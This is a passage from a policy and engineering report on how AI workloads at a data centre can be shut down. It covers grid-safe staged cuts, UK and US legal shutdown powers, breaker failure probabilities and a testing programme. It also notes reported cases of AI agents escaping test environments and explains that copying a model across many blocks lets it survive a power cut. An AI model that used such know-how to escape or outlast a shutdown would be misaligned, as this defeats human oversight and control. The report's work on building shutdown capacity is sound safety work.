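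The alert, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), dated 4 May, lists seven actions for grid companies, several of them directly relevant to a planned shutdown. Planners should find out how fast each data centre can raise and lower its load, in megawatts per minute. They should also look for cases where losing several data centres together would break their planning limits, including when customers start the reductions themselves. Operators should have a direct line to the data centres and joint procedures for emergencies. Where possible, a new site should be tested at full load and at no load with its computers installed, which would give the landlord a rare chance to rehearse turning everything off.

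Grid companies had to report their progress to NERC by 3 August, but the alert carries no penalty for ignoring the actions. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) set NERC a deadline of 31 December for a first set of binding standards. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November. According to Wharton, NERC's first phase won't set minimum requirements for staying connected through a fault. He expects those in 2027. Such requirements would have kept more of the Virginia load on the grid, but they wouldn't prevent an owner or utility from deliberately cutting the power.

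### A staged cut

The example site draws about 130 MW, roughly 0.1% of PJM's load that July morning. Losing it would barely affect a grid of that size but might affect the local substation, so the landlord should still phone the utility. Shutting down in stages matters for a campus of 1,000 MW or for an order that covers many sites.

Suppose a 1,000 MW campus sheds its load in ten steps of 100 MW, five minutes apart, so that the last step comes 45 minutes after the first. Five minutes is a reasonable interval because the operators in Virginia needed about three to start correcting the voltage, and smaller steps would give them less to correct. The grid operator can lower generation before each step and ask the campus to wait if the voltage hasn't settled. The Texas order's 525.5 MW in 30 minutes averages about 18 MW a minute, close to this plan's 20 MW a minute.

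The blocks running the dangerous model shut down first. If they draw 30 MW, they stop in the first minute, and other customers' work can shut down over the remaining three-quarters of an hour. Grid safety conflicts with a fast halt only when the model occupies most of the campus. In that case, the developer can immediately block the outside network and halt the jobs in software, but GPUs draw much less power when they stop computing, so a fast software halt across the campus also causes a sudden drop in power demand.

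Batteries could resolve part of this conflict. If 1,000 MW of servers stopped at once and on-site batteries immediately began charging at the same rate, then reduced their charging steadily to zero over ten minutes, demand on the grid would fall gradually instead of suddenly. The batteries would have to absorb about 83 MWh. UPS batteries are normally kept full and couldn't absorb this energy, but the storage that some AI sites use to smooth their demand may have spare capacity. Load banks, the large electric heaters that technicians use to test generators, could also absorb the power for as long as they can get rid of the heat.

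Turning off the servers at a site already running on its generators has no further effect on the grid, because the site's load left the grid when it switched over. The generators may overspeed and trip if the whole load is removed at once, but they are no longer needed by then.

Orders that cover a region need the most care. Dominion, the Virginia utility, lists four clusters of data centres whose peak loads total about 7,300 MW, although they may not all peak together. An official who ordered all of them to stop at noon could remove nearly twice as much load as the July 2026 fault did. The official could avoid this by staggering the sites' shutdown times over several hours, or by letting PJM set the sequence, provided PJM knows which sites the official wants stopped first.

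## Legal orders to shut down an AI data centre

A government that wants a data centre switched off needs legal authority as well as a physical means of cutting the power. The landlord at the example site has promised its tenant not to interrupt the power, so its site manager will ask what right a caller has to order a shutdown. Few laws give anyone the right to order the shutdown of an AI workload. The most detailed attempt to create one is a clause that British MPs and peers tried to add to a cyber security bill in 2026. The only large forced withdrawal of AI models so far, in the United States in June 2026, relied on export controls.

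### What an order has to settle

Suppose a minister decides that the developer's model, which runs on 30 of the example site's 100 blocks, must stop. The law has to specify who may make that decision, who may make it if the minister can't be reached, and what standard of evidence applies. Requiring proof will probably make the order come too late, but allowing orders based on suspicion will lead to more mistaken ones.

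Which company receives the order largely determines what stops, because each of the three holds different controls. An order to the developer achieves nothing if an intruder has locked the developer out. An order to the landlord works regardless of the state of the software, but it stops the whole site unless the landlord has a list of which 60 breakers to open.

Staff at the site then have to check that the order is genuine. A caller can falsely claim to be from a minister's office, so the night shift should hang up and ring a number it already has. The deadline has to leave time for that call and for the physical work. Staff would breach an order to stop "immediately" even if they started at once, because three technicians working by hand need about 20 minutes to open 60 breakers and over an hour to open all 200.

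If the recipient of an emergency shutdown order can wait for a court to hear its appeal, it can keep the model running in the meantime. The practical answer is for the recipient to obey first and go to court afterwards, which makes compensation the main remedy. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, the site earns about $3.6 million a day from its 50,400 GPUs, including $2.5 million from the 70 blocks that don't run the model.

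### New clause 12

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the UK's rules on the computer systems behind essential services. Data centres above a certain size will count as essential services. In June 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an addition to the bill, set out in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Eleven other MPs sponsored it, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, along with one independent. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the amendment as a way for the government to intervene when an AI system threatens lives, essential services or national security.

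New clause 12 would have let the government create "last-resort powers" through regulations, rather than creating a shutdown power directly. The clause would have been useful in an emergency only if ministers had already written those regulations.

The regulations could then let the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system that it runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of a relevant computer system, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

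ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who later took up the idea in the Lords, wanted to stop a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. The Bill defines a compromise broadly, so a power that requires an existing compromise may still come early enough to do that. An amendment in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) spells out that the definition includes "anything which enables" unauthorised access. A minister could therefore probably act against a model that had planted a way into the electricity network's computers but had not yet used it. The power would not cover a model that had only shown dangerous abilities in a laboratory test.

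The regulations would also have to place four kinds of duty on data centre operators:

- They would need the technical equipment to carry out a shutdown.
- They would need a secure channel on which to receive the minister's direction.
- They would have to hold regular exercises in receiving and carrying out a direction.
- After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps against a repeat before they could resume.

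Breaking any of these requirements would be an offence. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing the offence, or was about to, officials could themselves close the premises or turn off the systems. They would then have to give written reasons and tell the operator of its right to go to the High Court, which could cancel or change the requirements and order compensation.

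That right arises only when officials use these enforcement powers. An operator that promptly obeyed a mistaken direction would have to rely on judicial review, the ordinary way to challenge a minister's decision in court, which rarely leads to damages. The clause therefore gives better financial protection to an operator that refuses than to one that cooperates. The minister would have to send Parliament a report on every direction within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses.

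### The clause at the example site

New clause 12 defines a data centre operator as "a person who operates a data centre". At the example site, the landlord fits this definition most naturally. The landlord could meet the first duty by fitting motors to its 200 breakers, and the second with a dedicated phone line and a set of codes.

The landlord could shut down the whole site on a minister's direction, but it couldn't shut down a single AI system unless the cloud company told it which blocks to turn off. The landlord is even less suited to the review before restart, which would require it to explain what went wrong and prevent a recurrence, because the logs belong to the developer and the cloud company.

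The Lords version of the clause, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), partly fixes this by putting the same duties on "AI providers". The term covers anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale, which would include the developer. The cloud company still doesn't clearly fit either definition. It doesn't run the building and may not deploy any AI systems, yet it controls the scheduler, the network and the BMCs. A court might decide that it operates part of the data centre, but the clause should name cloud companies because it depends on them.

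The Commons wording was also limited to AI systems made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. As background to the proposals, ITPro cites several incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and breached outside companies. A model being tested may not have been released yet, so an attack by it could fall outside the Commons wording, however severe. The Lords version also covers AI systems "operating from data centres", which would include those being tested or trained there.

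Neither version deals well with more than two of the four occasions for a shutdown described at the start. An AI agent that attacks a hospital network meets the trigger, and an intruder who uses the developer's model for such an attack may meet it too. A training run that behaves oddly inside the cluster doesn't meet it unless the run affects a relevant system outside. An intruder who steals the weights with ordinary hacking tools doesn't meet it either, because no AI system contributed to the compromise. In a fire, the fire service has its own powers.

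### What became of the proposal

The Commons debated new clause 12 on 16 June 2026 along with many other proposals, but never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records votes on three other amendments, all of which failed. The Bill then passed its third reading without a vote.

In the Lords, Clement-Jones proposed the revised clause with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. Their version sets a maximum sentence of two years in prison for operators and providers that neglect their duties. It also renumbers the subsections without updating the cross-references, so the part on High Court relief refers to the wrong powers. Clement-Jones separately proposed letting the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, inspect the most capable systems and require a provider to suspend one that failed its safety standards.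 This power would apply directly to the developer and could be used without a catastrophe in progress. The peers brought these proposals to a Grand Committee, which doesn't hold votes, so nothing the government opposes can pass there.

The government opposed the last-resort clause. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes a BBC report, the Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain wouldn't stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The BBC judged that the government's opposition made the clause unlikely to become law.

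Clause 43 of the Bill already contained a power to give directions on national security grounds. A minister might be able to use it to order a regulated data centre to switch systems off. If so, the last-resort clause would mainly add preparations, such as installed equipment, a secure channel and rehearsals. These are worth having because an order is of little use if the staff on duty can't verify it or carry it out.

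The government has also proposed a second kind of direction, about suppliers. A minister could order an organisation to stop using, or to disable, another company's product if it posed a risk to national security. This could remove a model from a power company's control room, for example, but the model would keep running for everyone else. The table compares the supplier direction with the Lords version of the last-resort clause.

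| Matter | Last-resort clause | Supplier directions |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of State | Secretary of State or Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster |
| Evidence | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk | The minister considers that a supplier's product could put national security at risk, and that the order is necessary and proportionate |
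| Recipient | Data centre operator or AI provider | The organisation that uses the product |
| Deadline | Left to regulations | A reasonable period, stated in the order |
| Publicity | Report to Parliament within seven days | Published notice, though the minister can withhold details and forbid the recipient to discuss the order |
| Challenge | High Court, once officials have used enforcement powers | Clement-Jones proposed an appeal to a tribunal within 28 days against penalties and findings of a breach |
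| Compensation | High Court may order it | No provision in the new clauses |

On 19 October the government proposed an amendment about AI itself. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that regulations will set out the details after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspections would give a minister better evidence for an order but would not by themselves stop a model from running.

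The Bill was still before Parliament on 16 November, when a Lords committee called the government's approach to national resilience complacent. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a major vote on the Bill was due eight days later.

### California's SB 1047 and later laws

SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024, would have placed shutdown requirements on developers of AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions under which it would shut the model down, and consider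 whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure.

A second set of duties applied to companies that operate large computing clusters. When a customer rented enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to check the customer's identity and be able to promptly shut down the resources the customer was using.

At the example site, these duties would have fallen on the developer and the cloud company, which hold the selective controls, whereas New clause 12 put its duties on the landlord. The Californian approach would stop one model without disturbing the other 70 blocks, but it wouldn't help much if an intruder controlled the cluster's software. SB 1047 also wouldn't have let an official order an emergency shutdown. The state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction against a company that broke the law, but that is slower than phoning the site.

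Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued mainly that a law based on a model's size and cost would miss smaller models used in risky settings and give the public a false sense of security. The shutdown duties were not his main objection.

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law a year later without either shutdown duty. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also relies on safety plans and incident reports.

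Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that fails to comply. The Commission can use this power to have an endpoint closed in Europe. The power doesn't extend to the data centre or oblige a cloud company or landlord to prepare for a provider that can't or won't comply.

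In the United States, members of Congress have since proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which ITPro links to security incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, raised the case in the debate of 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). She described it as a decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to one model, Fable 5.

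The two descriptions differ in scope, possibly because US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A company that can't reliably check every user's nationality may have to withdraw a model from everyone to keep it from foreigners.

This was a withdrawal of access, in the terms used for software stops. Export controls restrict who may receive something, so Anthropic could comply by closing the models to users, without cutting power to any server or involving a landlord. The models returned within three weeks, so the weights survived. The GPUs could have been used for other work in the meantime. Such an order does not require anyone to erase weights, preserve logs or have an outsider check that every copy has stopped, so it falls well short of a secure halt.

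The dates give only a loose limit on how long this took. An MP in London was discussing the decision four days after the order. Closing an endpoint takes minutes at most, so most of any delay would have come from lawyers and managers working out what the order covered.

The episode is good evidence that a government can use a law written for another purpose to make a cooperative developer withdraw a model from the market at short notice. It is weak evidence about harder cases, because Anthropic controlled its own systems and had a strong commercial reason to obey. An order addressed only to the developer would have done little to stop an intruder or a model already running on someone else's servers.

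### Proposals for shutdown capacity

Several research proposals would build the ability to halt AI workloads before anyone needs it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) argues that governments should prepare for a coordinated halt, including by tracking AI chips and concentrating them in registered data centres that inspectors can monitor. An official who wants to stop a model first has to know where it could be running, so even a basic register of large sites, with the control list and night-time phone numbers for each, would help a great deal.

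*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes using cloud companies as intermediaries. They would keep records of large customers, verify where possible what those customers were doing, and act against any who broke the rules. This would fill the gap that new clause 12 leaves at the example site, because the cloud company can match jobs to blocks and stop one customer. The proposal also concentrates responsibility in a company that loses money whenever it acts against a customer.

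Other proposals put the control in the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (Petrie, 2024) describes chips that stop working unless they hold an up-to-date licence from a regulator. Existing chips with the right security features could receive the mechanism through a software update. The licences work like the expiring permissions that the developer can use at its own sites, except that the regulator renews them. If licences last a week and expire at evenly spread times, a regulator that stops renewing them shuts down half of a site's GPUs after three and a half days and the last after seven. Licences that last an hour would shut down the whole site within an hour, but an outage of more than an hour at the regulator would then stop every licensed chip in the country.

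*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) discusses requiring several parties to agree before chips can carry out a risky training run, as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. This protects against one reckless company or official. For an emergency stop, any one of the parties should be able to halt the run, and restarting it should require all of them to agree.

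None of this needs new chips at the example site. A minister's order could go to all three companies at once. The developer would close the endpoint, the cloud company would fence the jobs, and the landlord would send technicians to the 60 breakers. If the power meters still showed a load after 15 minutes, the technicians would open the breakers without waiting for further instructions. The order would work even if one or two of the companies had lost control of their systems, and it would leave the other 70 blocks running.

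### Arguments over the powers

The British government objected that a national switch can't stop AI elsewhere, and this is true of the development of dangerous models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued similarly in the BBC report that Britain would still be overtaken by superintelligent systems built in the United States. But the Cabinet Office's reply was about blocking access to models, and the clause also covered data centres. If an AI agent were attacking hospitals from servers in Britain, shutting down those servers would stop that copy, wherever the developer was based. The government's objection is much stronger when a model runs abroad or has already copied itself.

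Mistaken use of the shutdown power is a more serious problem. The Bill treats data centres as essential services because so much depends on them. Westminster Brief reports that the examples given in the Lords debate of July 2026 included patient records and financial systems. A shutdown meant to prevent large-scale disruption to essential services could therefore cause it. Neither new clause 12 nor the Lords version required the minister to weigh the harm from a shutdown against the harm it was meant to prevent. The government's supplier directions have to be necessary and proportionate, and SB 1047 required developers to consider how a shutdown would affect infrastructure. A similar test would improve the last-resort clause, as would a duty to use the narrowest stop likely to work.

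Such a duty would also protect other customers at the site, except when the landlord must shut everything down. Under the Lords version, only operators and providers are told of their right to go to court. Customers who lose service in a full shutdown should be told too. If the government expects to pay these customers, it also has a reason to ask for the list of 60 breakers beforehand.

A shutdown system could become a target. In the Commons debate in which new clause 12 appeared, MPs worried about hidden switches in imported equipment, and one said that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of Chinese-made buses. An attacker who could forge a minister's direction might shut down many British data centres at once, with the effects on the grid described earlier. If the secure channel operates the breakers remotely, the attacker needs only a stolen key. Using the channel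 to send a message to a person who has to ring back before acting is a few minutes slower but much safer, because the attacker has to deceive someone at every site. This second design is the better choice unless there is nobody on site at night.

Developers might respond by moving work to countries without such rules, though the direct cost of a shutdown gives them little reason to. Shutting down the whole example site for a one-hour exercise would lose about $151,000 in rent, compared with the $1.3 billion a year the site earns when every GPU is in use. Even if restarting took a full day, the loss would be under 0.3% of the year's income. Uncertainty about when a minister might order a shutdown is probably a stronger reason to move, and clear limits and compensation would reduce that uncertainty.

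Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, supports the shutdown power but told ITPro that it "only solves half the problem", because Britain relies on foreign providers that could cut it off. He recommends a policy of buying British, which would benefit Civo. The June withdrawal still supports part of his argument, because a decision in Washington removed a model from users in other countries, whose governments had no say in when it came back.

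## Calculating and testing whether a shutdown will work

An order to open 60 breakers stops a model only if the breakers open. Most of them will have stayed closed for years, because the site needs power to earn money, and a jammed breaker looks the same from the front as a working one. Oil companies, chemical plants and nuclear power stations have the same problem with emergency valves and switches, and their engineers can estimate the chance that such a device will fail when needed.

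### The chance that one breaker fails to open

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that has to act to prevent harm, such as a valve that shuts when the pressure in a pipe rises too far. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, rates rarely used equipment by its average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it doesn't act when called on. For one device,

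*PFD ≈ λ × T ÷ 2*

where *λ* is the number of dangerous failures a year that raise no alarm and *T* is the number of years between tests. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

Suppose a breaker jams closed once in 50 years on average, so *λ* is 0.02. Its PFD is 1% if electricians test it every year and 5% if they test it every five years. The calculations below use 1% as an illustration. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, also count the time a device spends under repair, which adds little if technicians fix it within hours.

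The simple formula assumes that a test finds every fault. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a paper from a maker of industrial controls, gives a version for tests that find only a share *C* of the faults. The rest stay hidden for as long as the device is in service, *L* years:

*PFD ≈ C × λ × T ÷ 2 + (1 − C) × λ × L ÷ 2*

If the yearly test finds 85% of faults and the breaker stays in service for 15 years, its PFD is 3.1%, three times the first estimate. A test can miss faults if, for example, a technician opens a motorised breaker by hand, which doesn't check the motor or the coil that an EPO button uses.

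The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) estimates how often a system that closes two valves when sensors detect too much pressure will fail. With perfect yearly tests, it fails about once in 777 demands. With tests that find 85% of valve faults and 90% of sensor faults, and slightly more cautious assumptions about shared failures, it fails about once in 295. In both versions, the valves account for roughly four-fifths of the risk and the computer that gives the command accounts for less than 1%. Breakers play the valves' role in a data centre, so testing them would probably reduce the risk more than buying an elaborate shutdown controller.

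### Backup devices and shared failures

Engineers often install two devices so that either can do the job, an arrangement they call one-of-two. Lundteigen and Rausand derive its PFD step by step. Either device can fail first, so first failures occur at a rate of 2*λ*. The failed device stays that way for *T*/2 on average, and the chance that the other fails in that time is *λT*/2. Both are therefore down at the same time at a rate of *λ*²*T*. That state lasts *T*/3 on average, because the second failure tends to come late in the interval. Multiplying the two gives

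*PFD ≈ λ² × T² ÷ 3*

or 0.013% for two of the breakers above. If electricians test the two at unrelated times, the figure is simply 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, which the calculations below use.

A two-of-three arrangement stops the work when any two of its three devices act. Its PFD is three times that of a one-of-two arrangement, but it is much less likely to stop the work by mistake. The table assumes that each device has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency and a 1% chance of a false alarm over some period.

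| Arrangement | Doesn't stop when it should | Stops when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 1% | 1% |
| One-of-two (either is enough) | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two-of-two (both must act) | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two-of-three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A two-of-three rule suits monitors better than breakers. For example, a developer could have a workload halt automatically when two of its three monitors stop reporting, so that one broken monitor neither interrupts the work nor leaves it unmonitored.

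All these figures assume that the devices fail independently. A common-cause failure disables several at once. Engineers usually allow for this by assuming that a fixed share of failures, called the beta factor, affects both devices. If the share is 10%, the one-of-two PFD rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%. Almost all of that comes from the shared failures, so adding more identical devices helps very little.

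The best evidence on shared breaker failures comes from nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Circuit Breaker Insights* covers 119 events between 1980 and 2000 in which one cause broke or weakened several breakers. In 54 of them the problem was failure to open, though every breaker in the group failed completely in only four. Most events came from wear, dirt and poor lubrication inside the breakers. Grease dries out and stiffens until the trip coil can no longer move the latch. Breakers on the same maintenance schedule tend to reach that point together.

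Tests found 60% of the events, while 21% were found only when the plant needed the breakers. After the breakers that shut down the reactor failed at Salem Unit 1 in February 1983, the regulator required separate tests of one of their trip devices. Those tests found many more failures, some of which had happened well before anyone noticed them.

### Why a second feed makes stopping harder

A rack with two power feeds needs only one of them to keep running, but shutting it down requires both breakers to open. If each breaker independently has a 1% chance of failing to open, the chance that the rack stays on is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%.

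The example site shuts down fully only if all 200 breakers open, and the chance of that is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. On average, two of the 100 blocks stay on, but in one attempt in 20, five or more do. If the site had one feed per block, all 100 breakers would open about 37% of the time, and on average one block would stay on.

The result also depends on when the electricians test the breakers. The 13% applies to a site where they test a few each week. If they test all 200 on one day each year, a shutdown the next day will open nearly every breaker, but by the day before the next test each has a 2% chance of being jammed. A shutdown on that day would have less than a 2% chance of opening all 200.

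Stopping only the developer's 30 blocks is easier. All 60 breakers open about 55% of the time.

### When an incomplete stop is enough

If the target is one training run synchronised across the whole site, losing 98 blocks halts it at once. Even if automatic recovery software restarted it on the two remaining blocks, the run would have 2% of its former computing power. A day's progress would then take about 50 days, which would give technicians plenty of time to reach the stuck breakers. The model also might not fit in the remaining servers' memory. Training several complete copies of the model side by side wouldn't change this much. With 12 copies, for example, each would need about eight blocks, so the two remaining blocks couldn't hold one.

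If a trained model fits in one block, a single block that fails to shut down can keep serving it. The chance that at least one copy keeps running depends on how many blocks hold a copy.

| Blocks holding a copy of the model | Chance that at least one copy keeps running |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 30 | 45% |
| 100 | 87% |

An intruder who wants a model to survive a power cut would therefore copy it to as many places as possible. Before calculating anything, an assessor must decide whether the shutdown should remove most of the computing or every copy of the model. A set of breakers can be adequate for the first aim but useless for the second.

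### Adding a second breaker to each feed

The owner can make a complete shutdown more likely by putting a second breaker in series on each feed, so that opening either one cuts the power. If the two breakers fail independently, a feed stays live in only 0.01% of shutdown attempts. Across 200 feeds, the chance that at least one stays live falls from 87% to about 2%.

If 10% of failures are shared, the probability that a feed stays live is 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)², or about 0.11%, and the chance of an incomplete stop is about 19%. This is still a large improvement, but the chance is nearly ten times higher than if failures were independent. The owner can reduce shared failures by using a different make of breaker, a separate supply for its trip coil and, where possible, a different maintenance crew.

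The 10% covers only the two breakers on one feed. A bad batch of grease could affect all 200 feeds. Breakers would then stick in clusters, so everything would work for long periods, but an occasional shutdown would leave dozens of blocks running.

Many sites already have a suitable second breaker upstream, such as the one at the UPS output. It usually feeds neighbouring blocks too, which is a problem only if the aim is to keep the other 70 blocks running.

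BMCs make a better second layer in one respect, because they have almost nothing in common with a breaker. Two stuck blocks contain 252 servers. If 1% of the BMCs don't respond, two or three servers stay on, with about ten GPUs in total, and many large models need more than that. But this layer may not work at all against an intruder who controls the BMCs.

### Whether 1% is realistic

A 1% failure rate is too optimistic for a neglected breaker. EC&M's *Safe Operation of Low-Voltage Air Circuit Breakers* (2024) cites a survey of electrical testing companies in which 10.5% of breakers did not operate at their first maintenance after years of service, and 22% did not trip at the correct current and speed. At a 10.5% failure rate, about 20 of the example site's 100 blocks would stay on. Even with an independent second breaker on every feed, only about one attempt in nine would cut power to the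 whole site.

The survey may overstate how often a shutdown would fail, because companies that sell testing supplied the data, and a breaker that fails to trip on excess current may still open when someone presses the button on its front. A well-run data centre should do much better. But EC&M also cautions that a breaker can seize without warning if nobody operates it regularly, and data centre staff have good reason to leave a closed breaker alone. An owner with no test records therefore has no basis for claiming a 1% failure rate.

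### Stops that nobody wanted

At 8:25 p.m. on 29 August 2021, the electricity supply at the New York subway's control centre dipped for a few milliseconds and some equipment stopped. Someone then pressed an emergency power off button, which had no protective cover, on a power distribution unit. At 9:06 everything connected to that unit lost power, according to Mass Transit's *MTA’s Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error*. Bloomberg's *NYC Subway Failed Because Someone Pushed the Wrong Button* reports that the system shut down for five hours and hundreds of passengers were stuck in tunnels.

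Nobody identified the person. Engineers concluded from the equipment's logs and the manufacturer's assessment that a manual press was the most likely cause, according to findings quoted on the NANOG mailing list. They advised keeping the electrical equipment's monitoring active so that staff could see its state. According to Mass Transit, the way maintenance was organised delayed the return of power. At an AI site, staff who find a hall without power would need readings from this kind of monitoring to tell an accident from a deliberate shutdown.

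Accidental presses of the emergency power off (EPO) button used to be a major cause of data centre outages, usually because someone mistook it for a door release, according to TechTarget's *emergency power off (EPO) button*. IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of failure* (2017) notes that since 2011, US wiring rules have allowed owners to put the button outside the computer room, though older installations remain.

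Unwanted stops from other causes are much more common. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), the Uptime Institute's latest survey-based study, found that 45% of operators who'd had an outage that mattered blamed power for the most recent one, down from 54% a year earlier. UPS failures were the most common power fault, followed by transfer switches and generators. The share blamed on fire suppression rose six percentage points, perhaps partly because of accidental activation. Only 96 operators answered the question about causes, and the study doesn't yet cover large AI sites, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

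Attackers can also cause shutdowns. Security researchers have repeatedly found flaws in BMC software and in network-controlled power units. Some let an intruder in without a valid password, and the intruder may then be able to switch off thousands of servers or disable the controls before the defenders need them. The usual precautions are prompt updates, a management network that can't be reached from the internet, and separate accounts for each hall.

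Whether a faster shutdown method is worth the extra risk depends on how often it causes unwanted shutdowns. Suppose the landlord installs a master control that opens all 200 breakers in seconds, a job that would take three technicians 67 minutes. If the control causes one unwanted shutdown every ten years, and each costs a full day's rent of $3.6 million, the average cost is $360,000 a year. If a real emergency has a 1% chance of happening each year, the control pays for itself only if stopping about an hour sooner would prevent more than $36 million of harm in that emergency. This calculation leaves out harm to customers from unwanted shutdowns, which could be larger than the lost rent.

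Ten separate controls, one per hall, would be better at most sites than a single control for the whole site. They take a few minutes longer to use, but an accident or a stolen password would stop only a tenth of the site.

### NVIDIA's objection to built-in kill switches

NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, opposes putting a stop control in the chip itself. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025, after Chinese regulators had questioned the company about its H20 chip and while US politicians were considering chip-tracking rules. Reber argues that a hidden control over every chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who learned how to use it could disable hospital scanners and air traffic systems as well as AI clusters.

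Reber's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with a backdoor for officials that the US government introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and it damaged trust in the products that used it. He adds that good security relies on several layers, so that no single weakness can bring down a system.

In functional safety terms, a universal switch is an extreme source of common-cause failure, because one stolen key could stop chips at thousands of otherwise unrelated sites. This is a strong argument against a secret, permanent switch that an outsider can operate remotely. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to make this argument, since foreign customers are less likely to buy chips that the US government could turn off.

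The argument is much weaker against the controls at the example site. Reber distinguishes hardware switches from optional software that customers know about and control, and he doesn't object to the software. The landlord knows about its breakers and the cloud company knows about its BMCs, and a key stolen from one site doesn't open the breakers at another. His point about layers also supports having several independent ways to stop a workload.

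Expiring chip licences, of the kind Petrie proposed, can be public, and they need no incoming command to stop a chip, so an attacker can't simply send one. But every chip still depends on the issuer. That risk is easiest to justify where chips are in unknown places or an owner refuses to cooperate, because site controls don't help there. Where the location is known and a landlord will act, breakers can shut the chips down without creating a weakness in every chip.

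### From a desk exercise to a live cut

Calculations can show which part of a shutdown is weakest, but they are a poor guide to how the people carrying it out will perform. In the Uptime Institute's study, 92% of respondents said that human error had contributed at least slightly to a significant outage, and 59% named failure to follow procedures as one of the most common forms of error. Those staff were trying to keep the power on, which they practise, and they may never have turned it off on purpose.

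Even a site with a Tier certificate needs its own programme of shutdown tests. It makes sense to start with tests that can't interrupt anything.

1. **Desk exercise.** The landlord, the cloud company and the developer talk through a scenario with the control list in front of them. Someone then announces that the scheduler is lying or that the duty manager's phone is off. This costs an afternoon and usually exposes missing names and numbers.

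2. **Unannounced call.** At 3 a.m. on a holiday, the developer's duty manager phones the site with a practice order. The technician verifies it and walks to the right breakers without touching them. A second call comes from somebody with no authority, and the technician should refuse it.

3. **One feed at a time.** Electricians open the A breaker on a block, check the meter, close it, and do the same on B. The racks stay on throughout. At four breakers a week, they get through all 200 in 50 weeks.

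4. **Software halt.** The cloud company fences a harmless test job on one block with the automatic recovery software running as usual. If staff quietly turn off the recovery software beforehand, the test proves much less.

5. **Live cut of one block.** The landlord opens both breakers while the test job is running. An hour's lost rent for 504 GPUs is about $1,500.

6. **Live cut of all 30 blocks.** The developer moves its customers to the fallback first. An hour costs about $45,000 in rent, so once a year is affordable. The best time to try the entire site is before the first customers move in.

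Testing one feed at a time carries some risk. While feed A is open, the block depends entirely on feed B, and a wrongly set breaker on B may trip under the full load. Starting with blocks whose jobs have just saved a checkpoint limits the work lost if it trips.

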